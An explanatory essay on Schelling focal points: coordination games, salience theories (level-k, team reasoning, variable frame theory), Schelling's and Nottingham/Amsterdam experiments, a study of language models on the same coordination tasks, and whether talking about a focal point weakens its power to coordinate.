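# Schelling points and communication: whether talking about a focal point destroys its power to coordinate

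## What a Schelling point is

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people choose because each of them expects the others to find it obvious. It matters when people need to coordinate their choices and several outcomes would work, as when two friends must meet at the same café or two armies must stop at the same line. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), while writing about bargaining, deterrence and limited war.

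In most of Schelling's well-known examples, the people involved cannot talk to each other, and many later writers have made that inability part of the definition of a focal point. What happens to a focal point once people can talk depends partly on how one defines the term, but much more on what sort of game they are in.

Schelling's first example is a man who loses his wife in a department store. They haven't agreed where to meet. He could try to guess where she will go, but she will go wherever she thinks he will go, and he knows that, and she knows that he knows it. This reasoning could continue forever. Yet the couple have a decent chance of finding each other, certainly a better one than if both wandered at random, because one place in the store may seem obvious to both of them, and each may be fairly sure that the other sees it that way too.

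### Several equilibria and no way to choose

Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In one of Schelling's puzzles, the simplest version of the couple's problem, two people name heads or tails without talking, and both win a prize if they name the same side. In the table, the first number in each cell is what player 1 gets and the second is what player 2 gets, with the prize counted as 1.

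| Pure coordination | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game: the players want to match and do not care which match they reach.

An equilibrium (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for the prize, describes each strategy as optimal against the others. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria, which is that a prediction everybody believes can hold only if it is an equilibrium. If everybody believed any other prediction, at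 least one player would do better by acting differently, and the prediction would fail.

When a game has only one equilibrium, that argument settles what rational players will do. The heads-or-tails game has three equilibria. Both players can choose heads, both can choose tails, or each can in effect toss a coin, in which case they match half the time. The argument rules out a mismatch as a prediction but gives no reason to prefer heads to tails. Neither does the payoff table, which stays the same if the two labels are swapped. Whatever the players use to choose must therefore come from outside the payoffs.

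Not every theorist accepted this. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked for years on a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling replied that any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everybody had accepted it. Such a rule would then work much as a focal point does. In a game as symmetrical as heads or tails, no rule based only on payoffs can favour one side of the coin.

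### What Schelling's respondents did

Schelling tried a set of these puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample of people. In each one, respondents succeeded only if they gave the same answer as their partner or partners.

| Puzzle | Leading answer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36, against 6 for tails |
| Circle one of six listed numbers | 7, just ahead of 100 | The first three numbers on the list took 37 of 41 |
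| Check one of sixteen squares in a four-by-four grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York City | The information booth at Grand Central Station | An absolute majority |
| Choose the time for that meeting | 12 noon | Virtually everyone |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
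| Vote for the winner of a second ballot | The leader on the first ballot | 20 of 22 |

Two respondents drawn at random from the heads-or-tails sample would have matched about three times in four, compared with one in two for coin tosses. In the grid, two such respondents would both have picked the upper left square about one time in three, while two people choosing blindly would land on the same square one time in sixteen. Nearly all the other respondents chose squares on the diagonal running down from that corner, so they had apparently seen a pattern too, but a less useful one.

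A focal point can be the most common choice without being a majority choice, so most attempts to coordinate on it may still fail. When Schelling asked people to name a positive number, two-fifths chose 1, not the majority reported in the Academy's account. A million dollars was the most common answer to his money puzzle, with fewer than a third of the responses, although all but three people named a power of ten.

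Schelling wrote a variant of the ballot question in which two candidates, Jones and Robinson, tied for first place. He meant it to show how hard it is to coordinate on a tie, but his respondents gave Jones 16 of 18 votes. The only reason he could find was that Jones came earlier in the list.

These are small, informal counts, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But they do show that people can coordinate without talking far more often than they would by chance, even in unfamiliar puzzles with many possible answers. Theorists still disagree about how people do this.

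### Prominence and uniqueness

Schelling identified two features that most of the successful answers share. The first is prominence, which means that the option stands out. Later writers usually call this salience. It need not depend on payoffs; Grand Central, for example, is no better a meeting place than many others.

What stands out depends on who is looking. Schelling suspected that his respondents favoured Grand Central partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at that station. He also imagined people lost on a flat circular plain, who might head for the centre. If the plain had an irregular outline, only people trained in mathematics would think of meeting at its centre of gravity, and only if they knew that their partners had the same training.

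The second mark is uniqueness, and Schelling's evidence for it came from maps. He asked people to imagine that they and a partner had parachuted into the area shown on a map and had to meet quickly. Each had a copy of the map, but neither knew where the other had landed. On one map with a bridge, seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so would have met, while four chose crossroads, each a different one. When he reversed the layout, with many houses and one crossroads, people chose the crossroads.

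With three similar houses on the map, two people who both decide on "a house" have only one chance in three of meeting, even though houses may well be more conspicuous than crossroads. Someone who notices this can expect their partner to notice it too, so both have a reason to look for something that occurs only once. The lost couple face the same problem if the store has several lost-and-found counters.

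Uniqueness also explains how a focal point can differ from a favourite. When people are asked simply to pick a positive number, their answers include 3, 7, 13, 100 and others, too many for any one favourite to be a reliable way to coordinate. But only 1 is the smallest positive whole number, and it is the most common choice when people have to match each other's answers.

Schelling thought that logic helps people find a focal point, but usually only after imagination has found a clue to work on. He thought poets might be better at this than logicians.

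### Games in which the players care about the outcome

In a pure coordination game, the players have the same interests. But Schelling's main subject was conflict, so he changed the heads-or-tails puzzle to make player A prefer that both choose heads and player B prefer that both choose tails.

| Schelling's mixed-motive game | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| A: heads | $3, $2 | $0, $0 |
| A: tails | $0, $0 | $2, $3 |

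This is a mixed-motive game. Both matches are still equilibria, because if A is going to name heads, B gets $2 by naming heads too and nothing otherwise. If both choose at random, each gets $1.25 on average (a quarter of $3 plus a quarter of $2), which is less than the $2 from their less preferred match. A player therefore has some reason to accept a focal point that favours the other side, and most of Schelling's respondents in both roles did name heads.

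Coordination is also difficult when everybody agrees about which outcome is best but trying for it is risky. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In Myerson's version, two people decide whether to approach each other in a friendly or an aggressive way.

| Stag hunt | Player 2: friendly | Player 2: aggressive |
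|---|---|---|
| Player 1: friendly | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: aggressive | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both friendly is an equilibrium, and the best outcome for both. Both aggressive is an equilibrium too, because a person who turns friendly alone drops from 2 to 0. Which choice is better depends on how likely the other player is to be friendly. Call that probability *q*. Being friendly then brings 5*q* on average. Being aggressive brings 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which comes to 2 + 2*q*. The friendly choice is at least as good when

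5*q* ≥ 2 + 2*q*, that is, when *q* ≥ 2/3.

So a player who thinks there is, say, a 60 per cent chance that the other will cooperate should still be aggressive in this game.

Myerson uses the idea of a focal point to describe how a whole society can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. He imagines two islands where people meet in pairs every day to play the stag hunt. The people on both islands are equally rational and have the same preferences, but everybody on the first island expects friendliness and everybody on the second expects aggression. Someone who acts friendly on the second island only makes himself worse off. Nobody can fix this alone, because people's general expectations have to change. An equilibrium can therefore be focal, through habit or history, and still be bad for everyone in it.

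Theorists disagree about how seriously to take the bad outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same type of game between two generals who both prefer peace but would rather fight than be caught unprepared. Its payoffs also give a threshold of two-thirds. Schelling thought peace was the most plausible result when the players are rational, carry out their plans without error and are certain of each other's payoffs, though the Academy notes that not all game theorists agree. But he also thought that a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could spread until peace broke down. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

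The last game looks much like the stag hunt and behaves quite differently. It is the prisoner's dilemma, again with Myerson's numbers.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: friendly | Player 2: aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: friendly | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: aggressive | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

With the same *q* as before, being friendly brings 3*q* and being aggressive brings 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*. Being aggressive brings exactly 2 more whatever *q* is, so even a player who is certain that the other will be friendly gains by being aggressive. When the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to be aggressive, even though they would both prefer both being friendly. A focal point can't help them here, because it helps people choose among several equilibria.

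Repetition can change that. Myerson supposes that the same two people play the dilemma first and the stag hunt afterwards, and that both follow the rule "be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on". A player who cheats in the dilemma now gains 5 − 3 = 2 but loses 5 − 2 = 3 in the stag hunt, so neither cheats. Being aggressive throughout is also an equilibrium, so the longer game has at least two equilibria, and what the players expect of each other matters again. A situation that looks like a dilemma in a single round may be a coordination problem over several rounds, and telling which it is requires some knowledge of the future rounds.

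### Competing definitions

Schelling never formally defines a focal point. He writes that most situations offer a clue for coordinating behaviour, a "focal point for each person's expectation of what the other expects him to expect" to do, and later he speaks of a reason for the "convergence of the participants' mutual expectations". Neither phrase mentions silence. He forbade communication in his puzzles so that only the shared clue could explain the result. In the same chapter, he argues that focal points also operate in bargaining with full communication. An even split, he points out, is no less symmetrical because the parties can discuss it. He grants that the clue probably has less force when people can talk, and that they may then settle on a different one.

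For Myerson, the focal-point effect occurs when anything in a game's environment or history focuses the players' attention on one equilibrium, so that they come to expect it and it becomes rational to play it. This definition is tighter in requiring an equilibrium, which excludes cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but looser about what can draw the players' attention. In one of his examples, two people could both claim a valuable object, and a fight would hurt them both. If an arbitrator tosses a coin and names one of them the owner, that announcement creates the focal point, and the other does best to give way even if the arbitrator has no means of enforcement.

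Myerson argues in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution* that animals without language can coordinate only on simple equilibria that their surroundings happen to cue, whereas people who can speak could make any equilibrium focal by describing it prominently and recommending it. On this view, talk is one of the main ways focal points arise.

Encyclopedia entries and online explanations often add the condition that people choose a focal point "in the absence of communication". The American Economic Association, in a short article published after Schelling's death, wrote instead that a focal point stands out as the natural answer "even if" the participants have had no chance to arrange anything beforehand. Under this wording, a focal point can work without communication but does not require its absence.

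The choice of definition affects whether one needs evidence to conclude that communication destroys focal points. Suppose the couple in the department store find a working telephone, mention the information booth and meet there. Under the encyclopedia wording, the booth stopped being a focal point when they spoke, so one could reach that conclusion without learning anything about how people behave. Under Schelling's usage or Myerson's, one has to find out whether people who can talk still converge on the option that stood out before, and whether they coordinate more or less often than they did in silence.

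### Common knowledge and cheap talk

Two more terms are needed to describe what a message does.

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first definition to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969 and its introduction into game theory to Aumann in 1976. Schelling imagines a conspicuous sign in the department store suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. Husband and wife can both see the sign, and each can tell that the other could hardly have missed it. If a shop assistant had instead whispered the suggestion to each of them separately, both would have heard it, but neither would know whether the other had, so each would have much less reason to go to the booth.

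Common knowledge is an ideal, and people can coordinate with less. Schelling's respondents had no common knowledge that their partners would say heads. Each guessed what their partner would guess, and this was often enough to coordinate.

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't change anyone's payoffs. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A signed contract with a penalty clause is not cheap talk, and neither is a public deposit that the speaker forfeits by breaking a promise, because both change the payoffs. Saying "I will be friendly" does not, so it can affect the outcome only by changing what the listener believes.

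The four tables show how much that effect could matter. In the heads-or-tails game, a player who announces "heads" and is believed has no reason to play anything else. The same is true in the mixed-motive version, although the two players would like to make different announcements. In the stag hunt, a promise of friendliness helps only if it raises the listener's estimate that the speaker will be friendly above two-thirds, so raising it from 30 per cent to 60 is useless. In the prisoner's dilemma no estimate is high enough, which is why Myerson remarks that suggestions of friendship there cannot be trusted.

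A listener may not believe a message even when believing it would help. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides on games where one player has information another lacks, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium". The messages in this equilibrium carry no information, so listeners are right to ignore them, which leaves speakers no reason to make them informative. Equilibria with informative messages can also exist when the speaker's and listener's interests are sufficiently aligned. Players who can talk may therefore face another problem of multiple equilibria, over whether to take each other's words seriously.

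## How people find a focal point without talking

Suppose two people who cannot talk must each choose one of five places: Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada or Ontario. They each win the same prize if their choices match, and nothing otherwise. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) put this question to people in Nottingham in *Explaining Focal Points*. Two people choosing blindly would match one time in five, but a random pair of the Nottingham participants would have matched nearly three times in five, because most participants chose Florida.

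How people find a focal point without talking affects what talking can do, because a remark made before the game has to influence whatever they were already using to choose.

### Where ordinary game theory stops

A player in this game has the same problem as Schelling's couple in the department store, because her best choice depends on her partner's, and his depends on what he expects of her. Lewis works through this reasoning in *Convention*. Suppose she comes to believe that he expects her to choose Florida. He wants to match, so he will choose Florida, and so should she. She could also start from a belief about what he thinks she expects of him, and reason to a decision in the same way. Lewis calls this replication, because each player reproduces the other's reasoning within their own.

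Players can derive one expectation from another by replicating each other's reasoning, but they need an initial expectation to begin. Two players who know only the payoffs and that both are rational don't have one.

The gap remains even when one outcome is plainly better. Suppose two players each choose High or Low. Matching on High pays each player 10, matching on Low pays each 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. Both choosing Low is still an equilibrium. As in the stag hunt, a player's better choice depends on the chance *p* that her partner chooses High. High is better when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/11. The theory doesn't guarantee that *p* is even that high. In practice, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) report in their review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, players often do choose the equilibrium that is better for both.

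A player who doesn't know what her partner will choose could assume that every option is equally likely. High is then worth 5 on average and Low 0.5. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, consider this a less exotic explanation of much of the data than theories that give players a new kind of reasoning. The assumption doesn't help with the five places, because each then has the same one-in-five chance of a match. To do better than that, the players have to use the places' names.

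### Three kinds of salience

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separate three ways in which a name could guide a choice.

An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to her mind first or appeals to her. A player with a cousin in Louisiana might choose Louisiana for that reason alone. An option has secondary salience for her if she expects it to have primary salience for her partner. The same player may switch to Florida because she thinks most people in Nottingham would name it.

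An option has Schelling salience if it is selected by a rule that would lead both players to the same choice if both followed it. For example, the rule "choose the odd one out" selects Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. The player needn't think that anybody likes Ontario or would name it on impulse. Schelling described the task as finding a key, and wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

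Mehta and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking people the same questions under different instructions. For example, they asked people to name any flower. Some could answer however they liked, while others had to try to give the same answer as a partner. If primary salience alone mattered, the two groups would answer alike. If people relied on secondary salience, those trying to match would mostly choose the flower that the free choosers named most often. If they relied on Schelling salience, they might instead choose a flower that few people would name freely.

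The people who were trying to match agreed much more often, so primary salience can't be the whole explanation. In slides on communication, Geurts (2015) describes the difference as one between what is salient "for me" and "for us". But the result doesn't show which of the other two kinds of salience people used, because both often lead to the same answer. For example, a rose may be both the flower that most people like and the standard example of a flower.

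### The coordination index

To compare groups, researchers use the coordination index, which is the chance that two people drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *n* people choose among *m* options, and *m*<sub>j</sub> of them choose option *j*, then

CI = Σ *m*<sub>j</sub>(*m*<sub>j</sub> − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

where the sum runs over all the options. The top line counts the ordered pairs of people who match, and the bottom line counts all the ordered pairs. In Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so

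CI = (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722 ≈ 0.75.

People are less likely to match by luck when a question has more options. The normalised index corrects for this by multiplying CI by the number of options, so people who choose at random always score about 1. Schelling's respondents score 1.5.

In a large group, the index is roughly the sum of the squares of the options' shares, so it drops sharply when people split between options. If 80 per cent of the group choose one option, the index is at least 0.64. If those same people split evenly between two options, they contribute only 0.32.

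### Level-k reasoning

Level-k theory and the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory build on secondary salience. Both start from an imagined level-0 player, who chooses on impulse. In level-k theory, a level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player expects a mixture of all the levels below her own.

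Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of people would name Florida on impulse and no more than 20 per cent would name any other place. A level-1 player imagines a partner who chooses on impulse, so she picks Florida, although it gives her only a 30 per cent chance of a match. A level-2 player expects her partner to pick Florida and chooses it with more confidence, as does everyone at higher levels. So a slight preference among people who choose on impulse can lead nearly everyone who thinks even one step ahead to choose the same place.

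In the Nottingham answers, two randomly drawn participants who had simply chosen a place they liked would have matched 24 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Among participants trying to match, the rate was 58 per cent.

According to the theory, players only need to agree roughly about what other people would say without thinking. It therefore has trouble explaining how players coordinate on an option that hardly anyone would name on impulse.

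### Team reasoning

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different kind of thinking, called team reasoning. A player works out what would be best for the pair and then does her part in it, rather than starting with a prediction of what her partner will do. In the game of High and Low, both choosing High is obviously best for the pair, so she chooses High.

With the five places, she compares rules that both players could follow. "Choose the place you like best" would produce a match about a quarter of the time, judging by the free choices in Nottingham. "Choose one of the American states" would do equally badly, because there are four. "Choose the odd one out" would work every time if both players think of nationality, and so would "choose the most famous" if they agree on which place that is. She follows whichever rule looks most reliable, so team reasoning can lead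 to Florida or to Ontario.

Comparing rules doesn't always identify one best rule. In heads or tails, "choose the side people usually say first" works perfectly if both players follow it, but so does "choose the side people usually say last". Both rules serve the pair's interests equally well, so team reasoners still rely partly on salience to give them a shared lean towards one.

### Variable frame theory

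Bacharach also worked out what happens when players notice different things, and tested the idea with Michele Bernasconi in 1997. In variable frame theory, a player's frame is the set of features she uses to describe the options to herself. She can aim for "the Canadian one" only if nationality has occurred to her. If she notices nothing that distinguishes the places, she can only pick one at random.

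A useful feature must therefore single out one option, or a few at most, and be something the partner is likely to notice. These two requirements can conflict.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 90 per cent of players notice that Florida is the best-known destination and 50 per cent independently notice that Ontario is in Canada. Then 45 per cent notice both facts, 45 per cent notice only the one about Florida, 5 per cent notice only the one about Ontario, and 5 per cent notice neither and choose at random. Those who notice both must decide between Florida and Ontario.

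If they all choose Florida, a player who chooses Florida matches with probability

0.45 + 0.45 + 0.05/5 = 0.91.

If they all choose Ontario, a player who chooses Ontario matches with probability

0.05 + 0.45 + 0.05/5 = 0.51.

Each pattern is stable, because even when the others choose Ontario, a player who switched to Florida would get only 0.46. Bacharach's theory selects Florida, the pattern that is better for everybody. It uses a principle very similar to team reasoning, but applies it only to descriptions that the players actually have in mind.

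This also explains why an ingenious clue can be a bad one. Another Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Only 1979 is prime, but that is almost useless to someone whose partner isn't checking for primes.

### Two experiments with different winners

Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, to test cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning. Each had about 50 participants and its own set of 14 questions. Depending on their instructions, participants picked an option freely, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to coordinate with a partner who was also trying to coordinate.

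The main way to test cognitive hierarchy theory against team reasoning is to compare players told to guess with players told to coordinate. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, both groups should give the same answer, because both instructions lead players to the option that people are most likely to choose on impulse. Team reasoning allows coordinators to settle on an option that guessers would ignore.

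The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The average scores may help explain the difference. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports these averages on the normalised index, where blind choice scores about 1. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when picking, 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, so most of the improvement came when both players knew they were trying to match. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18, so most of the improvement had already appeared when people were guessing.

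Individual questions show the same thing. On the five places, the Nottingham guessers scored 2.77 and the coordinators 2.88, and both groups mostly chose Florida. The Amsterdam coordinators moved towards options that were the only ones to lack some feature, as Ontario lacks American statehood. (Aharon and colleagues had a language model sort the answers into types, so that finding depends partly on its judgement.)

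These samples were small and answered different questions, so they don't show that Dutch and English people reason differently. It seems more likely that people can do both kinds of thinking, and that they tend to predict each other when a list has an obvious popular favourite and look for a rule when it doesn't.

### Does salience give anyone a reason?

Some philosophers object that none of this makes the salient choice rational. If Florida stands out to two perfectly rational players, each certain that the other is rational, each still has a reason to choose it only if the other will. Salience alone therefore gives neither player a reason to choose Florida. On this view, salience pushes people psychologically, and they coordinate because human beings happen to feel the same push, which fully rational players might not feel at all.

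Lewis accepts that coordination may start with a tendency to pick the salient option as a last resort, when people have no better ground for choosing. People might have this tendency, or only expect it in each other, or expect each other to expect it. He thinks a mixture is most likely. Once she expects him to choose Florida, she has an ordinary reason to choose it too, so she may never need to pick it as a last resort. Coordination could succeed even if nobody had the tendency, as long as enough people believed that others did.

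This doesn't seem to solve the problem for the ideal players, who would still need a reason to hold the belief. It works much better for real people, who have plenty of evidence about what others notice.

In *Salience and focusing in pure coordination games*, Colman (1997) answers the objection with a psychological explanation of why people choose focal points and a justification that holds only for players who reason in a particular way. Team reasoning also justifies these choices only conditionally. If a rational person can legitimately ask "what should we do?", then choosing the odd one out among five places can be the right answer. A critic can still deny that individual rationality requires anyone to ask that question.

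Another reply is that the objection would rule out too much. Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience, in which an option stands out because it worked last time. But a precedent can always be followed in more than one way. Suppose a phone call drops and the caller rings back. The next day the other person makes the call, and it drops again. They would be following the precedent if the same person rang back as yesterday, but also if today's caller did. Lewis points out that any past case resembles a new one in countless ways, and that precedents help only because people notice the same few. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* defends the role of salience in this kind of learning from experience. If relying on what stands out is irrational, then so is following a precedent, and perhaps so is much ordinary learning.

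The dispute over whether salience gives people a reason to choose an option or just pushes them toward it is mostly about ideal players. In either case, salience moves people in a fairly predictable direction, and a person who knows this has good grounds for making the same choice.

### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 large language models. They asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders, and in the guessing and coordinating prompts they told it that its partner was another language model. The table shows normalised scores for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

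| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match more often than people in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but they also match often without being asked to. Asking people to "coordinate" instead of "pick" raises their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The same change raises Llama's score by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 both times. Much of the models' agreement therefore probably comes from closely related systems giving similar answers, with little adjustment to the task of matching a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people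 clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

The models and people also favour different answers. When asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose money, and two of them would have matched about 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54 per cent of the time. Among the five years, the models frequently chose 1979 because it is prime. Among the five places, they tended to choose the first one listed, sometimes explaining that another model would probably do the same. This might have worked if the order had not changed between runs.

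Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning didn't reliably help. The larger model often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option anyway. That makes some sense given Lewis's argument, since extra reasoning can't supply a shared starting point.

Changing the prompt had more effect. When a prompt placed both the model and its partner in Nottingham, the models nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of five times of the week, as most people there had. That prompt did not help with the five places. When a prompt recommended the option most different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, with a coordination score of 2.86. People scored 2.88 on the same question by choosing Florida. Each group coordinated about equally well internally, but a person and a model would seldom have matched.

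Under the coordination instruction and the plain prompt, a mixed sample of people and GPT-oss-120B scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The exact scores may not carry over to later models, because the main results come from open-weight models, several of them from 2024, with only smaller tests of newer commercial systems.

The models did better in a game where the clues were in the layout of a board. Two players each assigned every disc on the board to one of them, and both were penalized for each disc they disagreed about. Pairs of people scored about 51 points combined. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with recorded human choices, the combined score was about 61, because the model mostly assigned discs cooperatively and avoided disputes. The players' interests partly conflict in this game, and Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found in 2008 that such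 conflict often weakens focal labels among people.

### What a mere mention should do

Lewis gives an example in which merely telling a story can create a focal point. One person tells another about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. The next day, the two are separated in the subway themselves, and both may go to Charles Street. Neither proposed it as a meeting place, and it makes no difference whether the story was true.

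Now suppose that somebody says "Nevada" in front of both players before they choose among the five places. Primary salience alone predicts a modest effect, since Nevada will be on more people's minds and some of them will choose it. Level-k theory predicts something more abrupt. If players believe that the remark has made Nevada the commonest impulsive choice, everybody above level 0 should switch to it. If they believe that Florida still leads, none of them should. (Level-k models of real messages add assumptions about who tells the truth and who believes it, but a bare mention requires none.)

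A team reasoner can use the remark to form a new rule, "choose the place somebody mentioned", which picks out exactly one option. In variable frame theory, everybody in the room has almost certainly noticed which place was mentioned, so being mentioned could outweigh even Florida's fame. Both theories predict little effect if only one player heard the remark, because the other can't follow a rule based on something she never heard.

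An unfavourable mention would help distinguish the theories. If the speaker says that Nevada would be a terrible choice, fewer people should choose it on impulse, and level-k players should stay with Florida. But Lewis notes that a salient option can be "uniquely bad", and the warning singles out Nevada as clearly as praise would, so a team reasoner could still choose it.

If the speaker mentions Florida instead, all these theories predict that at least as many players will choose Florida as before. Mentioning a rival can make a match less likely, even if nobody criticizes Florida. If 80 per cent of players would have chosen Florida and the remark moves half of them to Nevada, these players' contribution to the chance of a match falls from 0.64 to 0.32.

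## What it could mean for communication to destroy a focal point

After the remark about Nevada, some players switch, others stay with Florida, and fewer pairs match. This may be what people mean when they say that talking about a focal point destroys it, but they may also mean something that would be true even if every pair matched.

### Three claims

The definitional claim is that an option stops being a focal point once people have discussed it. This is true under the encyclopedia's definition of a focal point, but not under Schelling's or Myerson's.

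The explanatory claim is that communication changes people's reasons for choosing an option. They may still converge on the same one, but because of what somebody said rather than because it stands out.

The functional claim is that people who talk coordinate less often than they did in silence. This is the claim with practical consequences.

The example of the couple in the department store shows how the functional claim can be false when the other two are true. Suppose six in ten such couples would find each other without a telephone, and nearly all would with one. Couples who used the phone to pick the information booth would say they went there because they had agreed to, but more couples would meet than without the phone.

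The reverse is also possible. Fewer pairs match after the remark about Nevada, but the players who stay with Florida still choose it because it stands out, so the explanatory claim is false for them.

Communication can also make players match less often on a focal point without making them match less often overall. Suppose Florida is the focal point and one player can send a message. If that player writes "Ontario", the pair will probably match on Ontario instead. Talk has then arguably destroyed Florida as a focal point, but the players have lost nothing, because they only wanted to match. The distinction matters more when some matching outcomes are better than others, because talk could then lead everybody to a worse one.

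### The argument for destruction

To get from the definitional or explanatory claim to the functional one, somebody would need an argument like this:

1. A focal point works through unspoken mutual expectation. Each player expects the others to choose the option, although nobody has said so.
2. Talk gives the players another ground for their expectations, namely what they have told each other.
3. Once they rely on what they have told each other, the fact that the option stands out is idle.
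4. An idle ground coordinates nobody.

So once people talk, the focal point no longer coordinates them.

Much depends on the word "unspoken" in the opening premise. A focal point clearly requires mutual expectation, but it is less clear whether it also requires silence, and several of Schelling's own puzzles suggest that it doesn't.

### Schelling's half-spoken games

In one of these puzzles, two players each write down one of five letters, and they win prizes only if they write the same one. The prizes differ between the players, and neither knows what the other stands to win.

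| Letter | Prize for the player who speaks | Prize for the player who listens |
|---|---|---|
| K | $4 | $3 |
| G | $3 | $1 |
| W | $1 | $4 |
| L | $2 | $5 |
| R | $5 | $2 |

One player proposes R, her best letter. Before the other can reply, the master of ceremonies announces that they weren't supposed to communicate and that any further word will disqualify them both. Schelling put some respondents in the speaker's position and others in the listener's. Five of the eight speakers wrote R, and so did eight of the nine listeners, although R was nearly the worst letter for the listeners. A random speaker and a random listener would both have written R with probability 5/8 × 8/9 = 5/9, or about 56 per cent, whereas two people choosing blindly would match 20 per cent of the time.

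The listener never accepted the proposal, so the players had no agreement. Little distinguished R before somebody said it. Schelling thought the strongest argument for choosing it was the question "If not R, what then?" He also thought the players would still choose R if the master of ceremonies swapped their prize lists or made every letter pay the same. He didn't test those versions, but if he was right, the remark alone had made R the focal point.

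He then imagines that nobody proposed anything and that a sign on the wall tells players to choose R in case of doubt. Like the sign in the department store, it would coordinate people who have said nothing to each other and promised nothing. Husband and wife may both think the café upstairs would be nicer than the booth, but no equally conspicuous sign names the café, so they do best to go to the booth. (Schelling reports no counts for either sign.)

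In the mediator puzzle, one player has lost $16 and another has found it. Under the house rules, neither gets anything until they agree on a reward. The owner offers $2, the finder demands half, and the house ends the argument by telling each to write down a final claim. If the claims add up to more than $16, the house keeps the money. A respected mediator then tells each player separately that two-thirds for the owner and one-third for the finder seems reasonable, perhaps rounded to $11 and $5. He adds that he is making the same suggestion to the other player, and leaves without waiting for an answer.

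All eight owners and all seven finders in Schelling's sample followed the mediator's suggestion, including the rounding, though he had no power over them. Schelling ran no version without him, so the result doesn't show how many would have agreed on their own. But the two sides had just been arguing over $2 and $8, and an equal split was less obvious than usual because one of them had owned the money. It's hard to believe that all 15 would have arrived at $11 and $5 without his suggestion.

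More information can also make a focal point weaker. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a tax of $25 without talking. Seven of the ten poorer respondents and five of the six richer ones chose shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people in both roles chose an equal split, which is a simpler focal point. The players didn't talk in this version either, but the same thing could presumably happen in a conversation that brought up too many considerations.

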